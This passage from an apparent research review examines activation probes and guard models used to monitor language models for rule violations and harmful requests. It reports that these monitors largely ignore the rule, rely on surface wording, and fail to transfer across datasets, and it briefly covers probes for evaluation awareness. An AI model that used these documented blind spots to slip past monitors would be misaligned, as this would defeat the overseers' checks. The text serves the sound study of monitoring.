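where $c$ does not depend on $a$. The squared terms cancel and leave a weighted sum. In the example with 15 dimensions, this comparison would recover the projection and its AUROC of 0.98, whereas the distance to the compliant mean alone gives 0.82. A company with representative examples of violations therefore has good reason to use them in the score. If each class has its own covariance matrix, the squared terms remain and the detector is quadratic again.

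*AASE* (2026) also monitors activations and includes a component for enforcing company policies, called Activation Policy Compliance. It is not training-free, because it trains lightweight probes on contrasting pairs. This difference may matter less than the choice of pairs, since trained and untrained detectors performed similarly in Sadhu and colleagues' experiments.

Sadhu and colleagues included GradSafe in their comparison. It needs no training but scores a text by the gradients it produces in the model, so each case requires a backward pass as well as a forward one, which together take about 200 milliseconds. The choice of reference examples mattered. GradSafe's AUROC on the compliance data was 0.564 with its original examples, which concern safety, and 0.908 with sixteen pairs of compliance examples.

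## Whether the score depends on the rule

Rule adherence depends on both the rule and the case, so a detector of it must change its output when a change of rule reverses the right answer, even if the conversation is identical. A detector that only recognizes cases that sound like violations cannot do this.

Sadhu and colleagues call this failure rule blindness. In their example, a rule requires a company to delete personal data within ninety days, and the company has kept some for four hundred. A guard model flags the case, but still flags it when someone deletes the rule or replaces it with an unrelated one. They looked for rule blindness in guard models and in their own Internal Compliance Score, which projects an activation onto a difference of means.

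### Removing or replacing the rule

Each text in their main dataset consists of a rule and a scenario. They changed or removed one of the two, computed a new direction from the altered texts, and measured how well that direction predicted the original labels of new cases. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B.

| What the text contains | Mean AUROC, 20 domains | Domains with a significant drop |
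|---|---|---|
| Correct rule and scenario | 0.9519 | |
| Scenario only | 0.9549 | 0 |
| Another rule from the same domain, and scenario | 0.9548 | 0 |
| Rule from another domain, and scenario | 0.9554 | 0 |
| Correct rule only | 0.5627 | 19 |

Deleting the rule did not lower the detector's score, and neither did replacing it with a rule on a different subject. A detector that applied the rule should have done much worse with the wrong one, since a rule about crypto assets doesn't apply to how a hospital handles patient records. A bag-of-words classifier improved from 0.896 to 0.931 without the rule, probably because the rule's words only added noise.

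Larger models gave nearly the same result. Deleting the rule lowered the mean AUROC from 0.9580 to 0.9565 in Llama-3.2-3B, from 0.9624 to 0.9604 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.9631 to 0.9604 in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.9528 to 0.9493 in Qwen3-8B. The drop was significant in two of the 20 domains for each Qwen model and in none for the Llama models, so the Qwen models may use the rule slightly. Sadhu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to give compliance verdicts, which raised its accuracy from 67% to 93%, but deleting the rule still caused no significant drop in any of the six domains they tested.

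The activations do contain information about the rule. A probe could tell fairly reliably whether the rule was on the same topic as the scenario, with a score of 0.90. But this information did not help predict whether the scenario was a violation.

These results reflect the dataset as much as the detector, because the scenario alone is almost enough to predict the labels. A direction computed from these texts therefore doesn't have to depend on the rule. Testing whether a detector can use a rule requires cases in which the rule determines the verdict.

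### One scenario under opposite rules

Sadhu and colleagues therefore wrote 208 pairs of texts. The texts in each pair describe the same scenario, but one includes a rule that permits the conduct and the other a rule that forbids it. This time they kept the direction they had computed from the main dataset. Its AUROC was 0.502 on the pairs, compared with 0.964 on the main dataset at the same layer. The equivalent directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B scored 0.504 and 0.489 on the pairs. This is stronger evidence than the deletion results that the score doesn't depend on the rule, because a detector that ignores the rule cannot do well on these pairs.

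Probes trained on the pairs themselves did much better. Logistic regression reached 0.874 on activations from the 1B model and 0.943 on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. However, every case with a permissive rule in this set is compliant, so a probe could succeed by recognizing permissive wording and ignoring the scenario. Sadhu and colleagues point out this flaw themselves.

Llama-3.1-8B judged these pairs with a within-pair accuracy of 87%, but GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 23% to 59% with the same prompts. The small model seems unlikely to understand rules so much better than the others, so these scores may depend heavily on how each judge responds to the prompt.

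Sadhu and colleagues also used pairs from *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark that supplies three policies for each conversation. Their detector scored exactly 0.5000 on pairs with the same conversation and opposite labels. This result adds little, because they say elsewhere that the two texts in a pair also have the same rule. If the detector saw only the rule and the conversation, its two inputs were identical, and any detector would have scored 0.5.

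### Two rules crossed with two scenarios

To remove the flaw in their own pairs, Sadhu and colleagues built a benchmark that crosses two rules with two scenarios. One example concerns simplified due diligence, a lighter form of the checks banks run on customers. The original rule allows these lighter checks for dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. The swapped rule exchanges the two limits. Both scenarios involve an account holding $2,500, which is retail in one and institutional in the other.

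| | Retail account, $2,500 | Institutional account, $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| **Original rule** (retail $1,000, institutional $5,000) | violation | compliant |
| **Swapped rule** (retail $5,000, institutional $1,000) | compliant | violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each verdict, so neither alone predicts the verdict. To get all four cases right, a detector has to find the account type in the scenario, look up the limit for that type in the rule, and compare that limit with $2,500.

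The benchmark has 200 templates like this one, 25 for each of eight domains, including privacy law, health records and the EU's AI Act. Each template gives four cases, 800 in total. A program set the labels by comparing the numbers, so the labels do not depend on anyone's judgement. A manual check of 45 templates found errors in four, all cosmetic.

### Why adding two scores cannot work

Suppose a detector gives the rule a score $f$, gives the scenario a score $g$, and flags the case if their sum is above a threshold $t$. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the original and the swapped rule, and let $S_r$ and $S_i$ be the retail and the institutional scenario. The violations lie on one diagonal of the table and the compliant cases on the other, and the scores on the two diagonals have the same sum:

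$$\underbrace{[f(R_1)+g(S_r)] + [f(R_2)+g(S_i)]}_{\text{violations}} \;=\; \underbrace{[f(R_1)+g(S_i)] + [f(R_2)+g(S_r)]}_{\text{compliant cases}}$$

If the detector flags both violations, the left side is greater than $2t$. If it passes both compliant cases, the right side is at most $2t$. The two sides are equal, so the detector gets at least one of the four cases wrong, whatever $f$ and $g$ are.

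The detector can get three of the four verdicts right. Suppose the original rule and the retail scenario each add 1 to the score, while the swapped rule and the institutional scenario each add 0. With a threshold of 1.5, the detector correctly flags the retail account under the original rule, which scores 2, and passes the two compliant cases, which score 1 each. But it misses the institutional account under the swapped rule, which scores 0.

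The detector ranks the four cases no better than chance. There are four ways to compare a violation with a compliant case, and the score differences are $\gamma$, $\delta$, $-\delta$ and $-\gamma$, where $\delta = f(R_1) - f(R_2)$ and $\gamma = g(S_r) - g(S_i)$. Each correct comparison is matched by an incorrect one, so the detector's AUROC within a template is exactly 0.5.

This limits what a linear readout can do. If an activation were the sum of a vector that depended only on the rule and one that depended only on the scenario, every weighted sum of its coordinates would have the form $f + g$. A linear probe therefore succeeds only if the model has already combined the rule with the scenario by the layer the probe reads. Likewise, a linear probe for the discount rule needed the product of the two coordinates.

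The proof does not apply to the whitening detector, because that detector squares its coordinates. If a coordinate is the sum of a part $u$ from the rule and a part $v$ from the scenario, its square is $u^2 + v^2 + 2uv$, and the last term depends on both parts together. A small neural network can also combine the two parts. If these detectors fail, the cause must be the information they receive or how they use it.

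### Results on the crossed benchmark

The table gives the AUROC and the share of templates for which a detector got all four cases right. The frozen scores are Internal Compliance Scores that Sadhu and colleagues calibrated on the main dataset, but they trained the two probes on the crossed benchmark.

| Detector | AUROC | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.500 | 0% |
| Frozen scores, three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
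| Whitening detector | 0.498 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard, with the rule | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Logistic regression, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.616 | 7.0% |
| Small neural network, Qwen3-8B | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge, one-token verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge, step-by-step reasoning | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Tossing a coin for each case would get all four right in 6.25% of templates. A detector that ignores the rule would never get all four right, because it gives each scenario the same verdict under both rules and so is right in exactly two cases. The zeros in the table are therefore what we would expect if a detector ignores the rule, not if it guesses at random. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies a similar standard to guard models for images, giving credit only if the guard reaches the right verdict on the same image under both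 policies.

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard do not receive the rule, so their results show only that they are unsuited to this task. The other failures are more informative because those detectors all had the rule in their input.

Training a probe on the crossed cases did not help with the 1B model. A difference of means, logistic regression and a small neural network all scored between 0.501 and 0.507. The table's two results for larger models suggest that those models combine rule and case to some extent. The logistic result is more relevant to linear encoding, because a neural network may do part of the combining itself. But the logistic probe's 7.0% has a 95% confidence interval of 4.2% to 11.4%, which includes the rate for coin tosses.

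Both judge results come from Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve most of these problems if it writes out its reasoning, but whose verdict is no better than chance if it has to answer at once. This suggests that detectors fail because they read activations from a single pass through the text, when the model has probably not yet worked out the answer. The logistic probe did slightly better on this model's activations than the model's one-token verdict, though the probe was trained on labelled examples of the task.

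Written reasoning lets the model solve the problem in steps. Once it has written that the account is retail and that the limit for retail accounts is $1,000, it only has to compare two numbers. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a similar change in probes that predict whether a model will intervene. Before the model reasoned, the probes did only modestly better than a classifier given the prompt's text, but after it had reasoned, they did substantially better.

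A compliance probe might therefore work if it read the activations after the model had reasoned about the case. But by then the model could simply output its verdict, and the probe would have lost its speed advantage. In tests of a different model, Qwen3-4B, written reasoning raised the average time per case from 0.24 to 8.4 seconds.

The reasoning result comes from one prompt and a random sample of 40 templates. The reported percentage and its confidence interval, 58.9% to 85.4%, match 29 successes out of 39, so the count evidently omits one template. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is solvable, but not that step-by-step reasoning is necessary. A model with more layers, or one trained on such comparisons, might solve it without that reasoning.

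### A guard that cites the right clause

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) describe Latent Policy Guard, a guard model designed to base its verdicts on the policy it receives. The model reads a list of rules and a conversation, then produces ten latent tokens, which are vectors it feeds back into itself in place of written reasoning. Four are for the user's intent and six for the relevant rules. Finally, it writes a short verdict, such as "unsafe, policy 3".

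Li and colleagues trained the guard to imitate the internal states of a teacher model that writes out its reasoning. They also gave each training example a different list of policies so the guard could not memorize the lists.

Li and colleagues had first tested existing models by deleting only the rule that a case violated, which makes "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned in writing. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to apply written policies, changed its verdict in only 36%. They infer that this training eroded its ability to reason about policies, though the two models also differ in size. Rule blindness can also be partial, since all these models changed some of their verdicts when the rule was deleted.

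Sadhu and colleagues then ran a similar test on the Latent Policy Guard itself. They took 200 violations from the crossed benchmark and listed each violated rule alongside four irrelevant ones. The guard flagged 182 of them. The table shows how often its verdict changed when they altered the list.

| Change to the list of rules | Correct verdict afterwards | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all rules | safe | 44.5% |
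| Delete only the violated rule | safe | 44.5% |
| Replace the violated rule with its swapped version | safe | 7.1% |
| Shuffle the order | unsafe | 7.5% |
| Add more irrelevant rules | unsafe | 2.7% |

In the bank example, the swapped version raises the retail limit from $1,000 to $5,000, so an account with $2,500 no longer breaks the rule. The guard changed its verdict in only 13 of 182 such cases. Yet when the violated rule was present, the guard correctly cited its position in the list 91% to 95% of the time.

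The 7.1% is about the same as the share of verdicts that changed when the rules were only shuffled. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) recommends subtracting the rate at which identical reruns of a judge disagree before attributing changed verdicts to the policy. If we use the shuffling result as a rough substitute for that rate, we see no sign that reversing the rule had any effect.

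The guard may cite the right rule just by matching its topic to the case. Both versions of the bank's rule mention dormant accounts and the other rules in the list don't, so either version is easy to find. To reach the right verdict, the guard must also compare the balance with the correct limit. An audit log with the right rule cited for every flagged case is therefore weak evidence that the rule determined the verdict.

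The training data may have encouraged this shortcut. The list for every unsafe training example included the violated rule. If few examples paired suspicious content with a relevant rule that permitted it, the guard could have learned to treat suspicious content and a relevant rule together as a violation. Training the guard on pairs of opposite rules is one way to test this explanation.

The guard scored lower on DynaBench with a policy than without one. Its AUROC was 0.913 with no policy, 0.681 with the correct policy, and 0.687 with the policy from an unrelated case. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that the policy text pushed useful parts of the dialogue past the guard's 1,024-token input limit. These figures therefore don't show how well the guard would use a policy if the whole dialogue fitted.

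### How much of the score is refusal

If the Internal Compliance Score does not depend on the rule, it may partly measure whether a case resembles something a model would refuse. Sadhu and colleagues tested this with a refusal direction computed without compliance labels. That direction still ranked violations above compliant cases with an AUROC of 0.863.

Measured from the usual baseline of 0.5, that would be 80% of the compliance score's advantage. But each score has its own selection null, 0.7747 for the refusal direction and 0.7135 for the compliance score. The ratio of the two margins over these nulls is

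$$\frac{0.863 - 0.7747}{0.952 - 0.7135} \approx 0.37.$$

By this measure, refusal accounts for about 37% of the compliance score's margin over its null. This estimate is rough because the two margins are measured against different nulls. The refusal direction also clearly beat random directions in only six to eight of the 20 domains.

The angle between the two directions supports the view that they overlap but are distinct. In the 1B model, their cosine is 0.15, nearly seven standard deviations above the value expected for random directions, but they are still about 81 degrees apart.

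Sadhu and colleagues also tried to build a direction that would have to depend on the rule. They computed it from texts that sounded equally bad but came with different rules, then removed its component along the refusal direction. The resulting direction had an AUROC of 0.605, below the null in 19 of the 20 domains, and deleting the rule still made no difference.

The directions for the 20 domains are also very similar. Their participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions they effectively span, is 1.47, compared with 18 for random vectors. This could mean either that they all detect a general tone of wrongdoing or that they all detect when a case breaks whatever rule comes with it. The tests with opposite rules favour the first explanation.

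### When the context is part of the request

Schwarz studied a related problem in safety detection, where the same subject can appear in a harmful request and in legitimate work. For example, one request might ask for help adapting a malicious program to attack someone, and another for help analyzing it during an authorized investigation. He computed difference-of-means directions for five models from ordinary sets of harmful and harmless requests, then tested the directions on 70 pairs matched in topic and form.

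The AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on the ordinary requests but fell to 0.701 to 0.860 on the matched pairs. The thresholds transferred even less well. The threshold for Llama-3.1-8B caught all 70 harmful requests but also blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate ones.

However, Schwarz found that probes trained on matched pairs could make the distinction. In the three models he tested this way, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs, and they also worked on two other collections of pairs. The activations therefore contained the information, and the original directions had missed it because of the examples used to compute them.

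Training on the right kind of cases helped much less on the crossed benchmark. A likely reason is that the wording of Schwarz's requests reveals which ones are legitimate. A classifier based only on words and short phrases reached 0.955 after training on the same pairs. In the crossed benchmark, no word in the rule or the scenario reveals the verdict, so a probe can predict the verdict only if the model has combined the two.

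### How far the finding reaches

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* is a preprint from the company Lexsi Labs, whose researchers designed both the benchmark and one of the detectors. Their own detector fails the test, so they had little reason to make the test unfairly hard. But a single group chose the templates, prompts and layers, and an independent replication would strengthen the result.

Most of the rule ablations and the refusal comparison use a model with 1 billion parameters, and the detectors in the crossed test use activations from models with at most 8 billion. Probes trained on the crossed cases did better on the 8B models than on the 1B model. Much larger models may combine rule and case well enough in one pass for a linear probe to read the result, so these experiments cannot rule out that language models in general linearly encode rule adherence.

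Every template also requires a detector to pick one of two limits and compare it with a number. Other rules are simpler to apply. A rule against emojis, for example, only requires the model to connect the ban with an emoji in the reply. Detectors might be more sensitive to changes in such rules, and a crossed benchmark with a wider range of rules could test this.

The whitening detector scored 0.498, but Sadhu and colleagues had not calibrated it on the new rules. They used the regions and thresholds that Rachmil and colleagues had computed for their own policy categories. The score therefore shows that the detector does not extend to new rules on its own, but not how it would perform after calibration.

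Calibration can also let a detector that ignores the rule classify cases correctly, as long as the rule stays the same. Suppose the bank calibrates a detector on labelled cases under its original rule, all with balances between $1,000 and $5,000. In this range, retail accounts are violations and institutional accounts are compliant, so the detector only has to tell the two account types apart. It can do this without reading the rule, because the labels already reflect it.

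If the bank then swaps the limits, the same detector will get every case in that range wrong until someone recalibrates it with new labels. Recalibrating may be acceptable for a company with a few stable policies, especially if a language model can write the calibration examples cheaply. A provider that lets customers write and edit their own policies would have to recalibrate after every change that affects a verdict.

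## Surface cues and transfer to new data

If the words of a case already predict the verdict, a detector that ignores the rule may barely need the model's activations either. A lexical baseline tests this by fitting a simple classifier to the word counts of each case, with more weight on rare words. It ignores word order and can't compare a bank balance with a limit. If it does well on a benchmark, a detector can succeed there without applying any rule.

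Sadhu and colleagues compared lexical baselines with their difference-of-means detector, the Internal Compliance Score, on seven public compliance benchmarks. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Benchmark | Word counts | Internal Compliance Score |
|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 |
| SafePyramid | over 0.90 | 0.871 |
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | 0.700 |
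| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 |

Word counts beat the activations on four of the seven benchmarks. The activations' lead on FlexBench is within the margin of error and reverses under a looser definition of a violation. The activations score both high and clearly above the word counts only on OmniCompliance, the source of the 20 regulatory domains.

### How verdicts get into the wording

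Each OmniCompliance case consists of a rule, a scenario and an outcome that states the verdict, such as "fined EUR 725,000 for privacy violations". Sadhu and colleagues removed the outcome from every text they scored, so their main results don't depend on it. But removing it lowered the mean AUROC only from 0.968 to 0.952, which suggests that the scenario also reveals the verdict.

A writer who knows how a case ended can easily reveal the verdict through word choice, even without stating it. The writer might say that a company "failed to notify" its customers if the case led to a fine, but that it "promptly" notified them if it complied.

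Surface cues can predict labels even when experts assign them. Human experts labelled the 120 documents in AIReg-Bench, yet word counts score 0.957. Sadhu and colleagues attribute this to the documents' style, which was set before the experts read them.

On SafePyramid, a classifier using word counts from the rule alone scores over 0.90, while one using word counts from the conversation alone scores exactly 0.5. Presumably some rules are violated much more often than others in the dataset, so a classifier can predict violations from the rule without using the conversation.

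In IFEval, a program checks each response against its constraint, so nobody writes the text with the verdict in mind. Word counts and the Internal Compliance Score both do little better than guessing there, and the score failed to beat simple counts of formal features in any of the seven categories of instruction. The compliance benchmark with the most objective labels therefore provides almost no support for the detector. However, IFEval measures instruction following rather than rule adherence, so this result doesn't settle how well activations encode rule adherence.

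### Word counts and the whitening detector

On DynaBench, the whitening detector's best F1 was 86%, while a classifier using word counts reached 88%. This result is less damaging to the detector than it looks, because the word-count classifier was trained on other labelled dialogues from the test set, whereas Rachmil and colleagues calibrated their detector on examples generated by GPT-4o.

Sadhu and colleagues also fitted the word-count classifier to DynaBench's published training data and scored it on the test set. Its F1 was 51% to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Flagging every dialogue would have given an F1 of 66%. The words that predict the verdict in the test set are evidently different from those that predict it in the training data, so the whitening detector can't have succeeded just by learning such words from DynaBench's training examples.

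The wording of the test set could still have helped the detector indirectly. If the violating dialogues have a distinctive style, a detector that measures distance from compliant examples may flag them for that style without having learned it from labels. A closer comparison would train a word-count detector on the same invented examples and set its thresholds in the same way.

### A test fixed in advance

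Sadhu and colleagues set a stricter test for their detector before running any experiments. The detector had to beat the best of seven simple baselines by a statistically significant margin in at least 12 of the 20 domains. The baselines included word counts, text length, a dictionary-based sentiment score, the model's own yes-or-no verdict and the refusal direction. The detector failed the test because it met this standard in only 11 domains.

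The size of the detector's margin over the baselines matters more than the fact that it missed the target by one domain. The detector's mean AUROC was 0.952, and the best baseline in each domain averaged 0.925. In the domain for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the detector scored 0.863 and the best baseline scored 0.862.

An earlier calculation counted 13 passes, but it left out one baseline by mistake, and one domain passed only because of a rounding error. The missing baseline, a direction in the same model's activations that separates positive from negative film reviews, was the strongest of the seven. It had a mean AUROC of 0.914 on the compliance cases and was the best baseline in 14 of the 20 domains.

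Film reviews are unrelated to regulation, so this result suggests that violations in OmniCompliance are easy to recognize because their descriptions sound negative. A sentiment direction could miss violations like the courteous refusal in the landscaping dialogue.

The film-review direction is also read from activations, so its success doesn't show that activations contain no information beyond the words. The Internal Compliance Score did better than word counts in 18 of the 20 domains, but the additional information may not concern compliance. The test was also somewhat strict, because choosing the best of seven baselines separately in each domain favors baselines that did well by chance.

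### What remains after removing surface features

Sadhu and colleagues tested more directly what activations add to surface cues. They used linear regression to remove whatever they could predict from a text's vocabulary, sentiment, length and entropy (a measure of how varied the text is). The remainder still had a mean AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.587 for random directions under the same procedure, and it scored higher than they did in 18 of the 20 domains.

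This is evidence for the more demanding version of the first premise, that activations carry information about the label beyond the surface of the text, but it does not show precisely how much. Linear regression removes only what a weighted sum of the chosen features can predict, so a cue that depends on word order could remain. The regression can also remove too much. If every violating text contained the word "failed" and no compliant text did, it would remove the whole signal, even if the model had correctly applied the rule to each case.

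The detector is also sensitive to the order of the text. Rewording the instructions around each case left the AUROC at about 0.947, but putting the rule after the scenario lowered it to 0.668, even though the rule and the scenario were the same. The detector uses only the last token's activation, which seems to reflect the most recent text more than the rest. A company that moved its policy from the start of a prompt to the end could therefore make its detector unreliable, even if the policy's wording stayed the same.

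### Probes that recognize phrasing

Research on malicious requests has found the same kind of problem. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained linear classifiers on the last token's activation in seven models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. On new requests from the datasets used in training, accuracy was almost always above 98%. They then tested the classifiers on three other datasets: Dolly, which contains harmless requests, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain malicious ones. The table shows accuracy in percent for the two Llama models.

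| Model | Malicious training data | Same datasets | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Each of the three new datasets has only one class, so these figures show how the classifier performs at a fixed threshold, not how well it ranks requests. In the first row, it flags 29% of the malicious HarmBench requests and 14% of the harmless Dolly ones. In 0.29 × 0.86 = 25% of the possible malicious-harmless pairs, only the malicious request is above the threshold, so the classifier ranks the pair correctly. It ranks 0.71 × 0.14 = 10% incorrectly because only the harmless request is above the threshold. The flag rates don't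 determine how it ranks the other pairs, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.90.

The last row is harder to explain by the threshold alone, because that classifier flagged 5.4% of the harmless requests but only 0.5% of the malicious ones in HarmBench.

To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious requests while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers recognized only 8% to 37% of the altered requests as harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%. The classifiers had evidently learned to associate the original phrasing with malice.

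Individual words also caused them to make errors. They flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which include how to kill a Python process. In tests by Sadhu and colleagues, the Internal Compliance Score flagged 44% of the harmless questions.

Two further results suggest that the activation classifiers rely on surface features. Classifiers that used only short word sequences, not activations, were mostly over 95% accurate on the datasets used in training. The activation classifiers were also 94% to 98% accurate at the first layer, before the model had done much processing.

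Wang and colleagues' experiments don't establish their conclusion that this weakness is inherent to probing. The training data contained no harmless requests with the phrasing of malicious ones, so training did not require the classifiers to separate phrasing from harm. Schwarz trained probes on pairs matched in topic and form, and those probes did distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones. Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, and the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time on every dataset tested. The weakness may therefore come mostly from the choice of training examples.

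*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect. When the researchers removed the most predictive words, the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. This means the probes almost always ranked harmless prompts as more suspicious than malicious ones, whereas probes with no information would have an AUROC of about 0.5. Removing the words must therefore have left or created some other difference between the classes.

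Researchers can also confuse properties other than topic and harm with surface features. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* tested probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being evaluated. The probes responded mostly to the structured format typical of benchmarks and failed on free-form prompts. Sadhu and colleagues also cite *Linear Probes Rely on Textual Evidence*, by Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2025), as evidence that linear probes rely on surface cues more generally.

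### From one dataset to another

A detector that relies on the wording of one dataset should do worse on others. Within OmniCompliance, the Internal Compliance Score transfers well. About 68% of test cases share their rule with a case used to compute the direction, but leaving these cases out did not lower the AUROC. A direction computed in one regulatory domain scored 0.943 on average in the others, and at least 0.79 for every pair of domains. However, all these cases come from one collection, so its domains may share a writing style.

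Sadhu and colleagues therefore combined OmniCompliance with ten other datasets. Three come from TRIDENT, a benchmark about professional conduct in finance, law and medicine, and seven concern safety. They computed a single direction from ten of the datasets and tested it on the eleventh, repeating this until each dataset had been the test set. The mean AUROC was 0.728. Random directions averaged 0.557, and directions computed from each dataset's own examples averaged 0.849.

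Word counts under the same procedure also averaged 0.728, but the two methods' scores differed widely on some datasets. When OmniCompliance was the unseen dataset, the activations scored 0.783 and the word counts 0.523. On TRIDENT's legal cases, the activations scored 0.549 and the word counts 0.865. The OmniCompliance result is the best evidence in these experiments that activations can reveal something that word counts from other datasets do not.

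This kind of transfer also takes more labels than the detector's ten calibration pairs suggest. With ten pairs drawn from all the datasets together, the mean AUROC was only 0.556. Ten pairs from each dataset, or about 100 in total, raised it to 0.707. The mean was slightly higher for larger models, at 0.761 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.758 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Transfer between safety and compliance data was much worse. A direction computed from OmniCompliance and TRIDENT averaged 0.55 on the seven safety datasets. A direction computed from the safety datasets averaged 0.48 on OmniCompliance and TRIDENT, but its scores varied widely. It scored 0.784 on OmniCompliance, 0.294 on TRIDENT's finance cases and 0.314 on its legal cases, so in finance and law it usually ranked violations as less suspicious than compliant cases.

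The label "compliance" is therefore a poor guide to which datasets resemble each other. The next table shows AUROCs for directions computed from one dataset and tested on another. Aegis 1.0 is one of the safety datasets.

| Direction computed from | Tested on OmniCompliance | Tested on TRIDENT finance | Tested on Aegis 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | 0.975 | 0.471 | 0.696 |
| TRIDENT finance | 0.439 | 0.837 | 0.489 |
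| Aegis 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.391 | 0.833 |

The Aegis direction does better on OmniCompliance than on new cases from Aegis itself. But the directions from OmniCompliance and TRIDENT finance can't predict each other's labels, even though both datasets concern compliance. These results are easier to explain if the OmniCompliance direction mostly represents a general impression of harm or wrongdoing, as the tests with opposite rules also suggested, than if the directions represent a general property of breaking rules. TRIDENT's violations may lack the features that create this impression.

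### Why a good ranking can come with a bad threshold

A direction's threshold may not transfer even when the direction itself transfers well. For each pair of OmniCompliance domains, Sadhu and colleagues set a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of compliant cases in one domain and applied it in the other. The AUROC barely changed and the median false-alarm rate rose only to 7%, but at the 95th percentile of pairs the false-alarm rate was 26% to 31%.

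A new topic may have the same effect as a new language or longer dialogues. If it raises every score in a domain equally, the cases keep their ranking, but more of the compliant ones cross the threshold.

Suppose that high scores are suspicious and that the scores of compliant cases are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold 1.645 above their mean falsely flags 5% of compliant cases. If a new domain raises every score by 0.17, that rate rises to 7%, and if it raises every score by 1, to 26%. Modest shifts like these would be enough to produce roughly the rates that Sadhu and colleagues found.

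Such shifts also matter when a company ranks cases from several domains in one queue. Suppose that within each domain, violations score 2 points higher on average than compliant cases, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1, so the AUROC is 0.92. If all scores in one of two equally large domains are 2 points higher, its average compliant case gets the same score as the other domain's average violation. The AUROC for the combined queue falls to about 0.84. An average of separate AUROCs, such as the 0.952 for OmniCompliance, does not reflect this drop.

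A company could try to correct the shift without labels by subtracting each domain's mean score. This works if violations are equally common in every domain. In the same example, the mean score is 1 in a domain where half the cases are violations and 0.2 in a domain where 10% are, so subtracting the means would introduce a shift of 0.8 where there was none. The company needs some labelled cases from the new domain to tell a change in topic from a change in the share of violations.

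### What training and varied data can add

Some researchers have designed probes for varied inputs. These probes need training, but they show how well activation monitoring can work with carefully chosen data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice.

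The researchers used GPT-4o to write the training examples. When they first asked for examples directly, the results relied too much on particular words, so they had GPT-4o invent a wide range of situations and then write requests for each in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also used a bag-of-words classifier to find and remove examples it could classify from their words alone. This is a good use of the lexical baseline because it removes shortcuts before a probe can learn them.

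The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six datasets that they had not seen in training, including medical notes and real conversations. This is much better transfer than Sadhu and colleagues found for compliance, but the comparison is loose because the models and datasets differ. Whether a conversation is high-stakes also depends largely on its subject, which a model can recognize without applying a rule. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may partly have learned how GPT-4o in particular labels "high-stakes" conversations, although human annotators largely agreed with its labels.

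Individual words could still cause the probe to misclassify a question. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

McKenzie and colleagues improved the probe's AUROC by adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used. With enough of these examples, the probe did better than Llama-3.3-70B prompted to classify the conversations. The synthetic data was still useful when they had 256 real examples.

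A probe with a high AUROC may still be too inaccurate to use alone. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%. If one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, then in a million conversations the probe would catch 430 of the 1,000 high-stakes ones and raise 9,990 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. Compliance benchmarks often contain roughly equal numbers of violations and compliant cases, so their F1 scores are a poor guide to how a detector performs when violations are rare.

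A probe can depend heavily on the length of its training examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In some tests, they hid an attack in a very long prompt full of computer code. The table shows how five probes did with thresholds that the researchers had set on short prompts.

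| How the probe combines tokens | Long prompts in training | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | no | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Learned weights (attention) | no | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Learned weights (attention) | yes | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest moving average | no | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Learned weights, highest ten-token window | no | 3.03% | 1.23% |

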